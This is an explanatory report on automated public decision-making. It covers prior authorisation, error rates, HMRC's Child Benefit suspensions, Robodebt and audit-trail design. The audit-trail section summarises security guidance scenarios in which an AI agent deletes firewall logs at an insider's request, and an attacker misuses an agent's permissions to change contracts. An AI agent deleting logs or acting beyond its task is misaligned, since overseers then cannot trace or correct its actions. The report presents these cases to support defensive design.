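The authority also has to make a separate decision to use automation for each type of matter. This decision explains the grounds for the automated procedure and the laws that apply to it, according to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) publishes its deployment decisions along with descriptions of the procedures. Before applying, a business owner can therefore find out the conditions under which software may decide the application.

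Individual cases still have some protection. Software at the Legal Register Centre refers any matter that doesn't meet the conditions to a person. The centre tells people when it has resolved their matter automatically, and they can ask for a review of a negative decision. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions against customers.

The law also allows a mixed procedure that could suit AI. Job Market Finland explains that software may do the rest once an official has reviewed the facts that need individual consideration. In a Finnish version of the benefits agency, a caseworker would establish whether a payment on a payslip was a regular wage and whether the household's circumstances called for an exception. Software would then apply a fixed rule to compare the wage with the limit and suspend the benefit. This reverses the approval gate, because a person establishes the facts and software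 takes the action.

However, an authority can fairly easily fall outside the law. At PRH, software sometimes prepares a draft decision for an official to handle, which does not count as automated decision-making under the law. If the official approves every draft without reading it, the applicant may be worse off than under full automation, because nobody has to publish a deployment decision for the software that prepared the draft.

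### German tax returns and the random sample

German tax offices have used prior authorisation on a much larger scale. Software checks each income tax return against a set of risk rules. If it flags nothing, it can issue the assessment without an official seeing the return. If an item stands out, such as a deduction far above last year's, an official receives a note about it and normally checks only the items noted.

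The software assessed 16.7 per cent of income tax cases automatically in 2024, up from 12.9 per cent in 2022, according to a federal government reply in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) puts that state's share at 15.93 per cent in 2024. The state's share reached 18 per cent in 2025.

Members of the state parliament understood the finance minister to have said that AI processed those 18 per cent. His ministry corrected this in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), explaining that the risk rules produced the assessments and that the tax offices used AI only for tasks such as research and translating public information. Outsiders can easily confuse risk rules with AI, although officials can read a risk rule line by line.

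Risk rules can still miss returns that need checking, and officials would not notice if they examined only the returns the rules flagged. The law therefore requires tax offices to pick a sufficient number of returns at random and examine them fully. Most states choose 2 per cent. In Rhineland-Palatinate, with more than 1.3 million assessments a year, that comes to about 26,000.

Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office, the Rechnungshof, checked whether officials had examined the randomly selected income tax assessments. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reports that 293 of the 488 it reviewed, or 60 per cent, had defects, and that tax offices had charged about 175,000 euros too little as a result. Officials had examined the random cases no more thoroughly than the rest. In four out of five, they had made no enquiries about the facts, and they often failed to check even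 simple claims, such as the distance between someone's home and workplace.

These defects also distorted the evidence about the rules, because federal and state working groups rely mainly on the random cases to improve the system. Suppose 5 per cent of returns contain an error that the rules miss. Officials who thoroughly examined 2,000 random returns would find 100 errors. If they noticed only one error in five, they would find 20, and the tax authority would conclude that the rules miss errors in 1 per cent of returns.

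The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before receiving training. In Bavaria, auditors found similar defects and suggested dedicated quality control teams. The finance ministry rejected this because there was no evidence from other states that such teams helped. The auditors pointed out that only one other state had them, so little evidence was available. By June 2025, after further training and other measures, the auditors considered their concerns largely addressed, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025).

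Prior authorisation thus reduces the number of cases people must review, but the remaining reviews have to be better than usual. The German example is also fairly mild, because an automatic assessment rests largely on figures the taxpayer supplied, and undetected errors will therefore often favour the taxpayer. A wrongful suspension, by contrast, takes money from someone who may only have sent in a payslip.

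### What approvers can know about a learned model

The people approving a rule can work out in advance how a fixed income limit will treat every figure, but they cannot know which payslips an AI system will misread. They can still estimate how often it will be wrong. If the benefits agency tests 1,000 randomly chosen "no longer eligible" messages and finds 50 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, or 11 to 19 wrongful suspensions out of 300 a day. The head of payments would have to sign for that number. This is an advantage of prior authorisation over a vague promise of human oversight, which lets a manager avoid stating how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable.

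The average can hide a much higher error rate in one group, though. If 40 of the 1,000 payslips came from seasonal workers and the system misread 20 of them, its overall error rate would still be 5 per cent, but half of the flagged seasonal workers would lose a payment by mistake. The approvers would notice this only if somebody had counted seasonal workers separately.

Systems that follow fixed rules can also fail. Engineers know the Maeslant barrier's reliability only as a probability, and its forecasts can be wrong. But they can examine the pumps, the power supply and the software separately and estimate how each might fail. It is much harder to predict which payslips a learned model will mishandle. Delay is also less harmful when suspending a benefit. Failing to close the barrier can flood a city, whereas suspending a benefit a day late costs the agency a small sum that it may be able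 to recover. A suspension is therefore hardly ever urgent enough to justify skipping human approval for speed alone.

A model can also change after people have approved it. If the agency uses a general-purpose model over the internet, the supplier may replace it with a new version. Suppose the update reduces the errors from 15 a day to 12, but all 12 now affect people with handwritten payslips from small employers. The supplier would reasonably call this an improvement, but the head of payments approved a different system. The French ruling on self-revising algorithms raises a similar concern, although here the supplier makes the change.

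Even an unchanged model may give different answers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that an AI agent may act differently on identical instructions because of built-in randomness or changes in the information around it. Testing each payslip once would not reveal this variation, so the agency would need to test at least some of them several times.

### Limits, trial runs and automatic stops

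One response is to set fixed limits on what the model can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend constraints that an agent cannot override, such as lists of forbidden actions. The benefits agency could limit automatic suspensions to one month and exclude seasonal workers from them. In the test above, this exclusion would remove 20 of the 50 errors but only 40 of the 1,000 messages, reducing the error rate from 5 to about 3 per cent. Approvers can examine such limits like any other fixed rule, even if they can't predict what the model will do within them.

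The agency can also test the system before its proposals take effect. For a few weeks, the AI system would propose suspensions without sending them to the payment system, while caseworkers continued to decide from the payslips. At 300 proposals a day, 20 working days would produce 6,000 to compare with the caseworkers' decisions. CISA similarly recommends starting on test equipment and moving to the real plant only after sufficient testing. However, a trial in April would reveal little about Christmas bonuses, and a trial of ordinary length is unlikely to include the worst storm in a century, so engineers have to simulate it.

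After a successful trial, the agency could start with 20 automatic suspensions a day and raise the number only if the results remained good. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing them after failures. For now, they also advise using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out suspending benefits.

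A rate limit restricts how many actions the software can carry out in a given period. If the agency normally suspends about 300 payments a day and rarely more than 350, it could set the limit at 350. If a faulty update then produced 900 proposals one morning, the software would hold 550 of them for a person to review. HMRC, the British tax authority, has used caps on new cases. But a cap does not expose errors that leave the total normal. If the model misread every payslip from one large employer, so that people were wrongly suspended, and missed an equal number of people who really were over the income limit, the agency would still suspend about 300 payments a day.

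An automatic stop can be based on the errors themselves. Suppose caseworkers recheck 30 randomly chosen suspensions every day, and the software pauses the trigger if they find at least five errors. At the usual error rate of 5 per cent, this would cause an unnecessary pause about once every three months. If the rate rose to 20 per cent, there would be about a 75 per cent chance of a pause on the first day and about a 93 per cent chance of one by the end of the second. At five minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours a day, compared with 25 hours for reviewing all 300 of the day's suspensions.

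These figures assume that the caseworkers find every error in their sample. If they found only half, the chance of a pause on the first day would fall from 75 to about 18 per cent. The German auditors' findings suggest that an agency should test this assumption before relying on it.

Pausing must also be safe. When the benefits agency pauses its trigger, claimants keep getting their money while staff look for the fault. Pausing the Maeslant barrier's computer during a storm could leave Rotterdam open to the sea unless someone else closed the gates. Even where a pause is safe, people must be able to take over the work, and CISA warns that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it. The agency would need some caseworkers to keep reading payslips regularly, even while the system works well.

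### When an approval should end

The approval should cover a specific version of the model, used with specific instructions for a specific purpose. If any of these changes, the system should stop triggering actions until someone has repeated the tests and renewed the approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to approved versions of their tools and keeping the ability to return a system to an earlier version. An agency that uses a supplier's model therefore needs a contract that lets it keep the approved version long enough to test the next one. If the supplier withdraws the approved version sooner, the agency has to go back to manual review until the next one is approved.

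If every small change needed fresh approval, the approvers could be overwhelmed and might start signing without reading. The agency could keep a fixed set of test payslips and run them automatically after each change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the suspension letter would need only a quick check, while a new model would need the full trial. But the people who want to make a change should not decide whether it is small.

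Some changes happen without anyone touching the software. In the Australian job-seeker scheme, an amended law made automatic cancellations unlawful even though the system worked as before. According to *Improving the reliability of the Maeslant barrier in the Delta21 configuration*, the sea is likely to rise further than the barrier's designers expected, so the same threshold will close the gates more often and wear out their parts sooner, making the barrier less reliable. If approvals expired after a fixed period, such as a year for the benefits agency's trigger, someone would have to review the rule even if nobody had reported a change.

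## Acting first and correcting afterwards

Even a carefully approved rule will stop some payments wrongly. Some people think a public body can accept this and let software act without prior approval, as long as those affected are told, can object easily and get a quick correction. Staff then spend time only on disputed cases.

At the benefits agency, reviewing a day's 300 suspensions in advance takes 25 hours. If all 15 wrongly suspended households phoned instead and each call took 20 minutes, staff would find the same errors in five hours. A claimant may also know something the file doesn't show, such as that the extra money was a Christmas bonus. But if only five of the 15 households phone, the other ten stay without their money. The cost test should therefore replace the reviewer's catch rate with the share of wronged people who object in time.

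Acting first and correcting afterwards depends on four conditions: notice, a simple way to object, fast reversal and no lasting harm in the meantime. The notice has to give people the facts they might dispute. "Your March payslip shows 2,400 euros" does this much better than "your income is above the limit". Objecting has to be manageable for someone who is ill or works shifts. The agency must also undo the action in every system that acted on the error, before the household needs the money.

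A library can easily meet these conditions when it blocks a borrower's card over a book she has already returned. The tax authority HMRC met few of them when it suspended Child Benefit for thousands of British families in 2025.

### A pilot with a payroll check

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of the case in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. It matched its records with another department's data and did not use AI.

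HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Airlines supply much of this data before departure, so it can include someone who booked a flight but never boarded. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries.

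In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC tested the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that the person still had a job in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them for evidence and found 61 per cent of them ineligible. That was 54 per cent of all the matches investigated, including those the payroll check had removed.

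HMRC considered the pilot a success and estimated that it had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. But the pilot also suspended payments to 1,411 people who turned out to be eligible. The payroll check could not have cleared all of them, because it does not cover groups such as the self-employed.

### The check that temporary staff could not do

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the wider rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, for instance about gaps in someone's pay, and HMRC thought it was too complicated for the temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the check to the end of the process, after child benefit had been suspended. HMRC later told MPs that it had wanted to "streamline the process", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

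The workshop also approved a 14-page form with more than 70 questions for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, but nobody tested it on claimants. In a third, unplanned change, the Home Office's matches covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some matches therefore concerned trips parents had taken before their child was born.

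No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of these changes. The National Audit Office reports that staff felt empowered to make the decisions themselves.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payment each time, before the claimant could reply. It told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension manually. But the process called for a suspension as soon as an enquiry opened, so the manual step did little to protect the claimant.

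One mother lost her payments after her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate and they never boarded, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Another had missed her flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. In both cases, HMRC treated a record of intended travel as emigration.

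Families in Northern Ireland were at particular risk because many fly out of the UK but return through Dublin and across the land border, which the data did not record. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem (Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

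By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38 per cent of the investigated matches as ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. In its press release, the National Audit Office said that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. This figure seems to leave out another 5,327 people, whose payments HMRC restored after belatedly checking the payroll records. The two groups total 14,156 people, or 59 per cent of everyone suspended. A few of them may not have been entitled, since HMRC had by then begun to accept a claimant's word over the telephone.

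### Complaints came too late

HMRC started small, opening between about 200 and 430 enquiries a week for seven weeks, then expanded rapidly from mid-September. But it only started deciding cases in October, so it expanded before it knew how the first ones would turn out.

Calls from claimants increased in early October, and by the middle of the month HMRC realised that it had to act. But in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October it opened another 9,839 enquiries, about two fifths of the total. A public body that relies on complaints to detect errors has to wait until people have received a letter, understood it and got through on the phone. If it keeps triggering actions at full speed during that time, it can do most of the harm before anyone intervenes.

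HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It apologised, trained staff to do a simpler payroll check, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by phone. A September 2026 letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee shows how long it took to clear the eligible claimants (Marks, 2026).

| Month | Confirmed eligible so far | Share of the July 2026 total |
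|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 17% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 75% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 89% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 95% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 100% |

Most families therefore got an answer before Christmas, but about 1,600 were still waiting at the end of December. HMRC backdated the payments, but it could not tell the auditors the average time taken to restore them because it had no data on this.

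The figures for ineligible claimants also need some caution, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. In January it told MPs that claimants in about 5,600 open cases had not responded and that it deemed them to have left the country. The number found ineligible then rose from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, so many of these findings are probably based on a failure to reply. People who have emigrated have little reason to reply, but people who are in hospital or whose letters went to an old address may not reply either. By July, the number had fallen to 9,300 as some people successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

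HMRC's early reports to Parliament were also unreliable. In January it said it had restored payments to 17,048 families, or 71 per cent. It later found it had counted some cases where it had never opened an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The correction made the programme look more accurate, but it also means that for months neither HMRC nor Parliament knew how often the suspensions were wrong.

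HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. But it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, and parents who had already filled in a 73-question form may not have wanted to start another claim for about £63.

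Members of Parliament criticised how HMRC had carried out the programme more than the idea behind it. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said HMRC was right to look for new ways to fight fraud but had been "cavalier with people's finances". Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, praised the pilot but called the first rollout "poorly managed". His committee opened its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, and invited written evidence until 3 July 2026.

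### Asking before suspending

Since HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, claimants flagged by a match get a letter instead of an immediate suspension and have at least a month to reply. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payment and gives them another month before making a final decision. It has also put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, shortened the form and let people send evidence online.

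At first, HMRC opened no more than 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. It raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. At 50 a week, the first rollout would have reached about 650 families in three months. Even if 59 per cent had been eligible, HMRC would have troubled fewer than 400 eligible families before it saw the pattern.

The travel data has the same weaknesses whether HMRC uses it to question a claimant or to suspend her payments. But the order of these steps determines who bears the loss from an error while HMRC checks the facts. If HMRC writes first, an eligible mother who replies in time spends an hour on it and may lose some sleep. If it suspends first, she also goes without her payments until HMRC has dealt with her reply. If HMRC had written first to all 14,156 eligible claimants and one in ten had not replied, about 1,400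 would have lost a payment.

In an internal report quoted by The Detail, HMRC argued that suspending payments first protects public funds and has the benefit of "prompting customers to contact us". The second claim is plausible, since people notice missing money sooner than an official letter. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout, so evidently many claimants did get in touch.

But a month's notice costs HMRC little. At the 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If all 9,010 claimants whom HMRC had found ineligible by April had two children, paying them for another month would have cost about £1.8 million, or about 3 per cent of the estimated £60 million in savings. HMRC might have recovered some of that money. On the same assumption, suspending payments to all 14,156 eligible claimants for a month would have withheld about £2.8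 million from families entitled to it.

Checking before paying can make more sense for a single large payment. If an agency is about to send £50,000 to a company it suspects does not exist, investigating after the money has gone may be useless. The agency could hold the payment for a few days while an official looks into it. A monthly benefit rarely needs to be held, because taking a month longer to check it puts only one more payment at risk.

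The new process seems to select cases better. According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650 of them, almost half of which concerned ineligible claimants. That share is provisional and may rise, because eligible people tended to clear their cases early in the first rollout. However, HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it had estimated over five years. To make up part of the shortfall, it is considering using a longer period of travel data, with a safeguard against opening enquiries about absences that predate a claim.

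### Whether wronged people object

HMRC's errors came to light within weeks, partly because families stopped receiving money they expected. People may be slower to challenge a demand for money they supposedly owe. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed calculation from 2015 to 2019, is a particularly large example.

The Australian government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, so she appeared to have been overpaid. She then had to prove that she had not been, often with payslips several years old.

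In June 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in a class action over the scheme. According to its judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them (88 per cent). The government took some of this money directly from benefits and tax refunds, so the percentage does not show how many people chose not to appeal. But the right to object evidently did not stop the government from collecting money from most of the people it pursued.

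Successful appeals did not stop the scheme either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his ruling, but the ruling applied only to the claimant in that case, and the tribunal did not publish it. The government kept using averages for another 32 months, until November 2019. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

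In Michigan, many people accused of unemployment fraud did not know that they had anything to contest. From October 2013, MiDAS, a computer system that also followed fixed rules, looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' records. It gave people ten days to answer questionnaires sent to their online accounts, which many no longer used because they had found work. If they did not answer, the system could treat their silence as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

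The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. About 44 per cent were wrong in cases where staff had some part. Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and had refunded about US$21 million by 2017. A court approved a further US$20 million settlement only in 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations.

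An AI system would not make people more likely to open a letter or log in to an old account. It could also make a valid objection harder to write, because the person may not be able to see what the system got wrong. A parent who never went to Portugal can see the mistake when HMRC writes that it has no record of her return. But if a claimant is told only that software flagged her income as "inconsistent", she does not know which document to send.

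A public body therefore cannot assume that people who stay silent have no complaint. When one objection reveals an error that may have affected others, the body should look for those people itself. HMRC eventually did this with the payroll check, restoring 5,327 payments without requiring those parents to prove anything. If the benefits agency found that its AI system had mistaken one supermarket's Christmas bonus for a wage, it could reopen every suspension involving a December payslip from that supermarket.

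### What a back-payment restores

Software can sometimes undo an action completely. If an error occurs while a program is changing a claimant's file, the database can discard the unfinished changes. This no longer works once the payment run is over and other systems have acted on the result. Developers then use a compensating action, a new step that offsets the earlier one, such as a back-payment after a suspension or a second letter correcting the first.

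The benefits agency needs to plan how to reverse the effects of a mistake before it switches on the trigger. If a payslip was misread, software has to reopen the file, release the arrears, send a correction and notify the housing office so it can restore the rent subsidy. Any of these steps can fail, for example if the claimant has changed banks, so somebody has to check that the money arrived.

Even when every step of a compensating action works, it can correct the agency's records without undoing all the harm to the claimant. Suppose a British family does not receive £195 of Child Benefit in March, borrows that amount for the rent and owes the lender £240 when the back-payment arrives in May. HMRC's accounts now balance, but the family is £45 worse off. If the family could not borrow the money, it may have missed the rent, and the back-payment would not remove the missed rent from the landlord's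 records or withdraw a notice to leave.

An agency could reduce such losses by adding a fixed sum to every back-payment, without waiting for a claim. A sum of £50 would cover the loan in this example, though not an eviction. Paying it to 14,156 people would cost about £708,000, a little over 1 per cent of the savings HMRC estimated. This would overpay families who had lost nothing, but also reach people who would never apply.

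Asking people to claim for their losses can add to the harm. The Public Accounts Committee surveyed people about several British schemes for those harmed by public bodies, and 76 per cent said that claiming was itself distressing or retraumatising (*System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026)). People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and many of these schemes deal with far graver harm than a late benefit. The committee wants an independent body to run the schemes, because trust collapses when victims have to rely on the organisation that harmed them.

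### Planning for recovery

Canada's federal guidance on AI agents treats "recoverability" as a design principle, meaning that people should be able to guide, pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe and stable state. The Government of Canada advises departments to make actions reversible where feasible, for example by keeping earlier versions of a file. It also tells them to assume that an agent, its tools or its login details may eventually be compromised, and to design the system to fail safely.

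Where an action can't be fully undone, the guidance recommends previews, human approval and clear ways to correct the result, such as withdrawing it or notifying the people affected. For instance, before the benefits agency's AI agent sent 300 notices, a caseworker could look at the list and open several letters. Once the notices had gone out, the agency could only write to everyone again.

Under the guidance, departments should also have lawyers identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate because nobody can fully undo its actions or the law does not allow a reversal. A good correction procedure is therefore not always enough. An agency might rely on one for a wrongly labelled file but not for a notice that ends a tenancy.

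The Government of Canada suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent and to fix an error, and how many cases the error affected. HMRC could not have reported the average time to fix, because it did not track when each family's payments resumed. A public body that wants to act first should produce these figures from a trial before it expands its use of the agent. In the benefits agency, staff could trigger suspensions on 20 test accounts, correct them and time how long the money takes to come back. If that takes nine days and most claimants' rent is due within five, the agency should ask its question before it stops the payment.

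## Audit trails: what happened and who answers for it

To correct a wrongful suspension properly, the benefits agency has to find out what caused it. Suppose the AI system misreads a claimant's payslip and her payment is suspended. When she phones, the payment system shows that a caseworker released the suspension, and the letter system shows a notice about her income. If the agency cannot trace either entry to the misread payslip, it can restore her payment but cannot find other people who lost theirs for the same reason.

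An audit trail makes this search possible because it connects the input to the action and protects the record against later changes. A technical log helps engineers keep the software running, and might record that a message took 212 milliseconds to arrive. A statement of reasons tells the claimant why the agency stopped her payment, but it may not mention that a model read her payslip. A public register describes the system in general and contains nothing about her case. The audit trail lets an outsider check whether the reasons in her letter match what the software and the caseworker did.

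### The record of one suspension

Suppose the claimant's March payslip shows a total of 2,400 euros, of which 550 euros is a bonus. Her regular wage of 1,850 euros is below the limit of 2,000, but the AI system reads the whole amount as her wage. A caseworker then releases the suspension at an approval gate. A usable record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
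|---|---|---|
| Chain identifier | A-58213, repeated in every later step | Which other actions followed from this payslip |
| Input | The March payslip as it stood on 2 April | Whether the payslip or the reading was wrong |
| Versions | Document reader 3.2, suspension rule 7 | Who else the same version may have affected |
| Output | "Regular wage: 2,400 euros", confidence 0.97 | What the AI system concluded |
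| Event | "No longer eligible", 2 April, 8:14 a.m. | Which message started the workflow |
| Approval | Caseworker 283, 10:32 a.m., after 41 seconds | Who released the suspension, and how quickly |
| Screen | Wage, limit and two buttons, but no payslip | Whether the caseworker could have seen the bonus |
| Action | Payment system stops the payment due on 30 April | When the household lost its money |
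| Reversal | Claimant phones on 4 May, money arrives on 8 May, rent subsidy resumes on 15 May | How long the correction took, and whether it reached the housing office |

The agency has to keep the version of the payslip that the system read. If the record only links to the claimant's current file and her employer sends a clearer payslip in May, an investigator will open the new one and find nothing that explains the suspension.

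The agency needs to store the model's original output, because running the old model again may give a different answer. The model's explanation of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it arrived at 2,400 euros, since it can be convincing without being accurate. The confidence score of 0.97 doesn't mean that the reading had a 97 per cent chance of being right, but once the agency has thousands of scores and later corrections, it can work out how often readings with that score are wrong.

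Developers can easily forget to log what the caseworker saw on screen. Caseworker 283 approved the suspension in 41 seconds although the payslip listed a bonus, which looks careless if the log lacks that entry. The entry lets an investigator see that the agency never showed her the payslip, so whoever designed the screen has more to answer for than she does.

The agency also needs records of suspensions that caseworkers refused or that expired unanswered. Otherwise it cannot calculate a refusal rate.

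### One identifier for the whole chain

The Netherlands has a new standard for such records, the Logboek Dataverwerkingen (data processing logbook). According to Digital Government's *Data Processing Logbook* (2026), version 1.0 gives Dutch public bodies a uniform way to document how they process data and link each activity to its purpose, legal basis and retention period. Logius, the government's digital service provider, wants organisations to record who consults or changes data, when and why.

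Logius' *Logboek Dataverwerkingen NEN7513 Extensie*, which relates the standard to a Dutch norm for healthcare logs, lists the fields that connect the steps. The "trace_id" stays the same throughout a chain, each step has its own "span_id", and the "parent_span_id" identifies the step that led to it. At the benefits agency, reading the payslip might be step A, suspending the payment step B, and stopping the rent subsidy step C. An auditor who starts with the lost subsidy can follow the chain back from C to B to A and find the payslip.

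This works only if every system passes the identifier on. If the payment system leaves it out of its "payment suspended" message, the housing office's record will begin with that message, and the auditor cannot trace the suspension back to the payslip.

The Dutch standard does not require organisations to share their records. Openness towards citizens was one reason for developing it, but Logius leaves citizens' access to a possible extension. The logbook depends on a well-kept register of processing activities, which some organisations still lack. An agency that wants to record the model version and what the caseworker's screen showed might have to add its own fields, which the standard's modular design allows.

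### Protecting the record

Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. If a caseworker enters a wrong date, she has to add a correction, and the original entry stays visible.

Chained hashes make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, the program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

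fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is the hash function. Suppose a day's chain has 300 entries and someone later changes the approval time in entry 120. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the forger recalculates that fingerprint, entry 121 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain.

Someone with full control of the storage could recalculate all 181 fingerprints from entry 120 onwards. The agency can guard against this by sending each day's last fingerprint to an outside body, such as the national audit office. The forger would then also have to change the audit office's copy.

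A hash chain cannot show that an entry was accurate when written, or reveal an action that no system recorded. The agency can find missing entries by comparing the trail with its payments. If 300 payments stopped but the trail contains only 297 suspensions, three are missing from it.

The AI system must not be able to alter the audit trail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend isolating AI agents so that they have no write access to logs. The Government of Canada wants departments to log everything an agent does and keep those logs in a system the agent cannot change. The surrounding software therefore has to write the log entries, for example by recording each request that an agent sends to the payment system.

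In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its files so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

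Even an intact audit trail can mislead if an attacker uses a trusted identity. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's name. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

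### When several agents share the work

A complete record can still be hard to use. In an example from the joint guidance, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and an error occurs. Each agent made a small contribution and kept its own log, so investigators struggle to determine which one caused the error.

At the benefits agency, one agent might plan the check, another fetch the payslip and a third compare the wage with the limit. If the second agent fetched last year's payslip, the third agent's log would show only a correct comparison. Agents may also create other agents, and their tools may act outside the part of the system that staff monitor. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the resulting logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured, so the entries that matter are hard to find.

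They recommend a single log of all exchanges between agents that also records which tools they used and what information they retrieved. People should be able to read the results without special software. An investigator could then start with a short summary, like the table above, and open the detailed logs only for the step that looks wrong.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for benefits. Its record-keeping rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system.

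Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A benefits system could therefore probably comply without recording who approved a suspension or what the caseworker saw.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, it may control some of the logs. The vendor has the same six-month minimum, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the rule for providers. The agency should still secure access to those logs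 in its contract.

Six months is a short time to keep records of a benefits case. After the unlawful cancellations in Australia, officials had to reconstruct decisions up to three years later. An agency should keep the record of an action for at least as long as the person affected can challenge it.

Like the rule on biometric matches, these duties apply only from 2 December 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that introduced its document reader in November 2027 and left the design unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without having to meet these logging duties.

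The GDPR already gives people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good.

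An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given a woman meaningful information about the logic involved in her credit scoring. The court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what the company should do in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the ruling as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may help.

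A company can still invoke trade secrets, but it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

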